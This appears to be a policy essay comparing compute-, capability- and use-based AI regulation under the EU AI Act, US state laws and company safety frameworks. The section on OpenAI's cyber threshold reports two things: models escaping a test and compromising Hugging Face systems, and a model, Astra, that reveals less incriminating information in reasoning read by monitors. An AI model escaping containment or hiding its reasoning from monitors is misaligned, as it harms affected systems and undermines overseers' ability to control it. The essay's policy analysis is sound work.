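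Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so the Commission could hardly plan its staffing around them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

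The Commission's lower figure, 10^23, comes from a recital of the AI Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission converted this into compute because compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the first proposal was 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The tenfold increase therefore reflected a view about whom the law should cover, not new evidence about how much compute makes a model general.

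### Which operations count

A threshold of 10^25 operations is precise only if developers know which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. They point out that scaling laws describe this stage, that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute used, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

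The point about fine-tuning holds less well than it once did. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, the stage after pre-training. They would count every operation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and every operation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It ran a search of about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move, while training on the move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would leave out more than 99 per cent of the operations.

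The Commission's rule is broader still. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, run safety tests, conduct failed experiments, and train auxiliary models such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

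Erben and colleagues would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store such data and train other models on it, much like text written by people, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. But this exclusion would reward developers for moving work from the training run to data preparation.

### A model on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 1 trillion more. One trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic. To produce them, the developer generated 4 trillion tokens with an older model of 400 billion parameters and discarded the worst three-quarters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two.

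| Work | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × (14 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic text it kept | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic text it discarded | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 12.2 × 10^24 |

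Heim and Koessler would stop counting after pre-training, at 8.4 × 10^24, and Erben and colleagues after fine-tuning, at 9.0 × 10^24. Both totals are below the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rule the total is 1.22 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. The compute used to generate discarded text, which the model never trained on, puts the total over the threshold. If the developer had published the synthetic data before training, it could have excluded the compute used to generate it and stayed below the threshold with the same model.

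Combining finished models raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer joining ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. Adding up their training compute gives 10^26 operations, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25. They favour counting the largest, because joining models mostly pools abilities the models already have, but they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission instead counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the combination.

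According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25, so ordinary fine-tuning will rarely exceed that threshold.

### Errors and outside checks

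A model's total training compute is an estimate, even when everyone agrees on what to count. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard methods, one based on chip use and the other on parameters and tokens, for 23 models with enough published information. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and by up to a factor of two in earlier work that relied on guesses for some inputs.

The chip method depends on the share of peak speed the chips reach, typically 20 to 60 per cent in language-model training. It also depends on the number format, because a chip's peak speed is usually about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The parameter method omits some of the work of comparing tokens in long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

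Errors of this size can decide whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it, but they matter little for models far from it. A developer might calculate 8 × 10^24 from the model's parameters and 1.12 × 10^25 from its own chip records, one on each side of the EU threshold. The Commission lets providers choose either method, within its 30 per cent margin. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Requiring both would also help expose mistakes, because a large gap between them would give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

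Defenders also value compute because outsiders can check it without seeing the model or its data. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. However, Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer could also split its training among several cloud companies, or belong to the same corporate group as the company that runs its data centre. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need other governments' cooperation to obtain their records.

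Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand technical documents from developers, evaluate models and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Transformer considers secret training runs very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive about hiding an entire run but less reassuring about models near a threshold, where a developer can lawfully stay below the line through its choices of data and methods.

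### How a developer rebuts the EU presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it calculated the figure.

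The provider can use the same notification to argue that the model should not count as posing systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider should supply benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts based on smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission will not exempt a capable model because of its safeguards, since it treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties.

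The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations that scores well below the leading models would have a reasonable case, while the provider of one trained with 3 × 10^26 would need much stronger evidence. Before refusing, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

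After filing the arguments, the provider must keep meeting its duties until the Commission tells it that the arguments have been accepted. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model on other grounds.

This procedure partly compensates for a threshold that stays at 10^25 while models improve. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a provider whose model falls behind the leaders has a better chance of getting it removed from the top tier. The provider still has to file a notification and comply in the meantime. But comparing a model with the leaders does not measure how dangerous it is. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon keeps that ability when better models appear, yet its provider could then argue that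 it no longer has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

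## The case for regulating by measured capability

Training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Suppose the first model that can break into well-protected software without human help takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and two years later another developer reaches the same ability with 2 × 10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^26 covers only the first model, although both would be equally useful to a criminal. A law that attaches to the ability covers both. It would also cover a small model that gained the ability through distillation, but not a huge model that lacks it.

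Legislators worry about advanced AI mainly because of what it can do, so supporters of capability-based rules see capability as the natural thing to regulate. But someone has to measure it, and tests of dangerous abilities are much less exact than a count of training operations.

### From tolerable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on risk, capability and training compute. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold names an ability at which a developer must add safeguards or pause. Training compute serves only as a first filter. Risk thresholds would be ideal for deciding when to require safeguards, but estimates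 of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for that decision. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

They therefore recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set the capability threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards.

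A simple case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that a certain model helps someone carry out a biological attack. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly:

R ≈ N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people who seriously try each year, s is the share of them who get the model's help despite its safeguards, and p₀ and p₁ are a person's chances of success without and with that help. If 20 people try, each with an unaided chance of 1 in 100,000, and the model has no safeguards, the limit allows each person's chance to rise by 0.001 ÷ 20, or 5 in 100,000. A model then crosses the capability threshold if it raises a novice's chance above 6 in 100,000. If safeguards stopped nine people in ten from getting help, the limit would allow a chance of up to 51 in 100,000 for those who still got it. This is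 why crossing a capability threshold usually leads to a demand for safeguards rather than a ban.

The answer also depends on N, the number of would-be attackers, which no test of the model can measure. If N is 200 instead of 20, the threshold without safeguards falls to 1.5 in 100,000. Because of such uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also observe that companies had mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

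How much risk to tolerate is a political decision, and other industries have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make this choice for AI, but companies now make it implicitly each time they release a model.

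### One cyber threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three fields, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity addresses the risk that a single person or group uses a model to attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. A model meets this threshold if it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

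Nobody can test a model on every critical system, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. It starts with automated tests and sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a way to make the model perform better.

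In the summer of 2026 OpenAI applied this procedure to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and went from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system.

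OpenAI's safety margin was to act when it could not rule out a dangerous level of capability. On 7 August, before the tests were complete, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it began tightening its controls at once. Anthropic's first policy instead used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had also moved towards acting on doubt. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because this was increasingly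 hard to rule out with confidence. Under this approach, weak tests do not automatically favour the developer, but someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to require action.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. On 1 September the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence it described came mainly from browser software and one operating system, so OpenAI had to use judgement to reach a conclusion about "many" critical systems.

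The framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments and paused internal activities that did not meet the new controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. It took some of these measures partly in response to a separate incident, in which its models had escaped a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

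OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When the company tested attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its visible reasoning, which some of the new monitors read.

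The threshold helped delay valuable training and restricted a product. But the framework had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI decided what they should be while preparing to release the model, and then decided that it had done enough. A law based on the same threshold could require a regulator to approve the safeguards in advance, or an outside body to make the final decision.

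### How the companies' thresholds differ

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of at least 12 companies. Most of these companies describe dangerous capability levels and check test results against them. They word the levels differently even for the same danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their biological and chemical thresholds.

| Threshold | Stated ability | Compared with | Company's stated response |
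|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic relevant training in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without people | Not stated | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
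| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Not stated | Maintain or improve existing protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |

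A model that taught a novice to grow a known pathogen without helping to spread it would meet OpenAI's High threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's first one. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is closer to a risk threshold, based on whether a model's help to people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. The companies also disagree about which abilities to include. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework.

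These differences matter because outsiders use the thresholds to judge whether companies are keeping their promises. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that the differences make it hard to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or to compare companies, and could encourage a race to the bottom. They propose common minimum thresholds and derive those for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm.

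### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's capability thresholds now have weaker consequences than its original policy promised. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company first committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

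OpenAI's framework also allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. In both policies the capability threshold stays the same, but what the developer must do on reaching it depends partly on competitors. This is a good reason to put such thresholds into law, since a rule that binds every developer in a market removes much of the excuse for waiting, except for developers with rivals outside the law's reach.

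Anthropic also revised the wording of its thresholds, changing the one for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research in April and July. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, so that further acceleration seems likely. For example, if AI had been improving ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean improving 81-fold a year. The July revision established that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company had to amend it twice in five months, even though cheaper training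 had not made the wording obsolete.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Capability in European law

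The EU AI Act's top tier is already formally based on capability, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" defined in Article 3(64). Under Article 51, these capabilities are assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks.

When the Commission itself designates a model, it uses seven criteria in Annex XIII. Only one is mainly about measured ability, covering benchmark results, how readily the model learns new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Three describe what went into the model (its parameters, data and training compute). Another covers the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or biological sequences. The last two concern the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

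More specific capability thresholds come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory generally defines measurable tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. As a signatory, OpenAI must assess manipulation for European purposes even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Both systems require capability thresholds but let each company set its own.

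### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon, while a relative threshold depends on how a model compares with the best current models. Suppose a law uses a test of hacking skill. In the first year the best model scores 50 per cent, and two years later the best scores 95 per cent and ten others score between 60 and 80. An absolute threshold of 60 per cent would cover no models in the first year and 11 in the third, while a relative threshold that covers only models matching the top score would cover one in each of those years.

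The relative threshold suits dangers that nobody has yet identified, which are most likely to appear first in the most advanced models. It also keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. However, a company's duties can end when a competitor releases a more capable model, a weakness the AI Act's definition shares.

An absolute threshold avoids that problem but needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the one before, a series of small improvements could enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model appearing to add much. But a rule with a fixed date continues to apply after society has adapted, for example by making the weapon easier to detect. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether the baseline for AI risk should include existing AI systems. They warn that if it also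 included the systems rivals are expected to release, each company could use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

Relative and absolute tests can work together. The Act's relative test determines which developers must assess their models closely, and the absolute tiers in the code help determine what those developers must do. Legislators could improve this arrangement by keeping a model in the top tier as long as it exceeds an absolute threshold, even if it falls far behind the leading models.

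### What supporters want

Some developers have long preferred capability to compute as a basis for regulation. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could encourage developers to manipulate their compute counts without reducing risk, and asked policymakers to consider alternative or additional measures. In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that advocates of regulation should have built technical standards instead of drawing compute lines. The disagreements between company frameworks support part of this argument, because a capability threshold can't work as a common legal trigger until developers and regulators agree on how to test for it. But legislators could use compute to decide who should run tests while those standards were missing, and they can replace the compute threshold once the standards exist.

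The leading companies now want outsiders to take a larger part in assessing models. Anthropic's policy says third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. It also says the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a serious obstacle for a law that needs a clear trigger. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and for public institutions strong enough to test models before release.

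In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also support thresholds with generous safety margins, but they object that company frameworks focus on spectacular misuse and neglect harms such as large-scale discrimination. More capability thresholds would only partly answer this objection, because discrimination in hiring, for example, depends more on how employers use a model than on any rare ability.

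## The case for regulating by deployment and use

A shoe shop can use the same language model to write its adverts and to choose which job applicants to interview. The model's design, training compute and abilities are the same in both cases, but only the second use can unfairly deny someone a job. Supporters of use-based rules conclude that the law should attach to the decision about the applicant, whatever software helps to make it.

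Laws that regulate use can last for decades. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring, however an employer selects people. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied it to a power company's written aptitude tests. In 2024 a federal judge let a rejected applicant's lawsuit proceed, partly under the same Act, against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. Congress didn't have to add machine learning to the Act first. American lenders must also give a rejected borrower the main reasons, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

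### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing emails, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text of the email is ordinary, and the danger lies in the attachment, which the model has no access to. The only way to make the model refuse such work is to make it refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. They would therefore rely mostly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

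The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, which are the main concerns of most use-based laws. It also accepts a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The phishing example also depends on the model doing only part of the attack. A model that carried out the whole attack would handle the malicious attachment as well as the email, so its developer would have a better chance of training it to refuse. This matters more now than in 2024, because models such as OpenAI's Astra can do much more of a cyberattack by themselves. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

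### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it instead applied strict standards to large systems, even when they performed only "the most basic functions".

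Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. This is an objection to regulating by size, but it supports a capability rule as much as a deployment rule. His objection about high-risk environments favours a deployment rule, though it is less persuasive against a bill about catastrophic harm. Someone who wants to make a weapon with a model will not comply with a rule for users, so the law has to reach the developer. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on training compute but imposes lighter duties.

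### The EU's high-risk list

Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, first decides whether the system is high-risk based on its "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the classification as a self-assessment supervised by national authorities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

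A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or lift, or is itself the product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Leaving the final decision to a manager does not take a system off the list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the draft guidelines.

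A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- looks for departures from a person's usual pattern of decisions, without replacing that person's judgement
- prepares material for an assessment

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal traits such as their performance at work. Software that sorts applications by date could therefore be exempt, but software that scores the applicants could not.

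A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Registration partly solves the problem with the New York rule, under which outsiders could not tell what a company's silence meant, but it does not help when a company never checks whether its system is on the list.

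For a high-risk hiring tool, the Act divides the main duties between the provider and the deployer, which here is the employer.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data for bias, write technical documentation, design the tool for human oversight, assess whether it complies | Train the people who will oversee the tool, and inform workers' representatives and affected workers |
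| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, check that input data are suitable, keep logs for at least six months, tell applicants about the tool |
| After a decision | Supply information to authorities that ask for it | Explain the tool's role to a seriously affected person who asks |

None of these duties applies yet. The omnibus moved the start date for the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU mainly attributed the change to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to start the duties only once it confirmed that standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

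A system already on the market before the start date is exempt from the duties until its provider significantly changes the design. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Commission proposed the high-risk list in April 2021, so employers and their suppliers will have had more than six and a half years' notice. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later, have applied since August 2025. A use-based rule may go out of date slowly, but it can take a long time to take effect, because someone has to work out what good practice means for each kind of use.

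### Colorado's statute on automated decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the law in April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

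Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions in seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers software that processes personal data if the output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The employer or other deployer must tell people about the software before using it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

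Only developers that marketed, configured or licensed the software for such decisions must tell deployers about its intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, normally after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. In a discrimination case under existing state law, a court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. For those uses, neither company can rely on a contract to pass the cost of its own fault to the other.

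Replacing the duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to give notice makes the law cheaper to obey but weaker. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation can correct a wrong date of birth, but can't tell whether the software also rejected an unusual number of other applicants over 50.

### Intended use in American medical law

The United States has regulated medical devices by intended use since 1938, when Congress defined a device partly by whether its maker intended it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The definition now covers software. An app that shows runners their heart rate generally needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration. Apple needed the agency's authorisation, which it received in 2018, for its watch to warn people of a possible irregular heartbeat. Both functions use the watch's optical sensor, but only the warning is intended to detect a medical condition.

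The FDA looks for objective evidence of what a seller intends, such as labels, advertising and statements by the seller's staff. The seller's knowledge that doctors use a device in another way does not by itself create a new intended use. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The last condition may be hard to meet with a large neural network, so how a system works can still matter under a rule based on use.

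This test works best for a product with one purpose. OpenAI said the health service it introduced within ChatGPT in January 2026 was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people can still describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong. Colorado's statute avoids adding a second set of rules for medical devices under FDA oversight by exempting them from most of its duties.

### From marketing copy to job applicants

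Suppose that in 2028, when both laws should apply, a retailer with shops in Dublin and Denver subscribes to a new general-purpose chatbot. The marketing team uses it for adverts, and the recruiters gradually find other uses for it.

| What the chatbot does | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts marketing copy | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Chooses who sees a job advert | High-risk | Probably not covered, because the statute excludes advertising |
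| Summarises applications for a manager | Possibly exempt as preparation, unless it profiles applicants | Not covered if the summary contains no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision |
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | Covered if the ranking affects who gets the job |

In the EU, the vendor's descriptions of the chatbot help determine who bears the provider's duties for the ranking. If the vendor advertises the chatbot as suitable for almost any work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk from the start, the vendor is its provider and the retailer is only a deployer. A line in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions does not help the vendor if its adverts show the chatbot sorting job applications.

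If the vendor clearly excludes such uses everywhere, the retailer changes the intended purpose when it starts ranking applicants and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then produce technical documentation for a product it didn't build. The vendor would normally have to help by supplying documents, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. But under the omnibus it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This gives vendors a strong reason to exclude hiring, even when they know that customers use the product for it. DLA Piper (2026) goes further than the draft guidelines and argues that the user, not the general-purpose provider, defines the intended purpose of such tools. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended "by the provider".

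In Colorado the retailer is a deployer and must give applicants notice and explanations. It does not become a developer, because it uses the software only internally. If the vendor did not offer the chatbot for hiring, it has no duty to supply documentation, so the retailer may have little to tell a rejected applicant.

Under both laws, the retailer has to notice the change of use, which is easy to miss. When a recruiter first pastes in 50 applications and asks for the best five, the retailer has not bought or installed anything new that would alert its lawyers. An AI agent told to fill a vacancy might even rank the applicants as one step of the task, without anyone having chosen to use it for ranking. A vendor that hosts the chatbot could look for such uses in its records, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. But if the retailer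 runs a downloaded model on its own computers, nobody outside the company can see what it does.

### Too many uses to list

Critics of purely use-based law argue that nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model in advance, and that deployers often can't repair the model's faults. They may not even be able to detect them. Suppose a model shortlists 30 per cent of men but only 25 per cent of equally qualified women. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex should see a gap of about 5 percentage points, but the standard error, a measure of how much the gap varies by chance, is larger than that:

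√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

The employer could not distinguish the bias from chance. With records of 10,000 applicants of each sex, the vendor could estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the gap would be obvious. The vendor could also correct the fault once for all its customers.

EU lawmakers faced this objection while negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the following month the member states agreed on a position that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lay in AI's applications, not in the technology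 itself, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding rules. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, and adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute.

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that a law needs to list only the uses that seriously affect people, and that legislators can update the list. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. An employer that can't repair a model can also stop using it for hiring and return the work to people. This is a remedy if the employer knows about the fault, but the vendor's right to opt out of cooperation makes the employer less likely to know.

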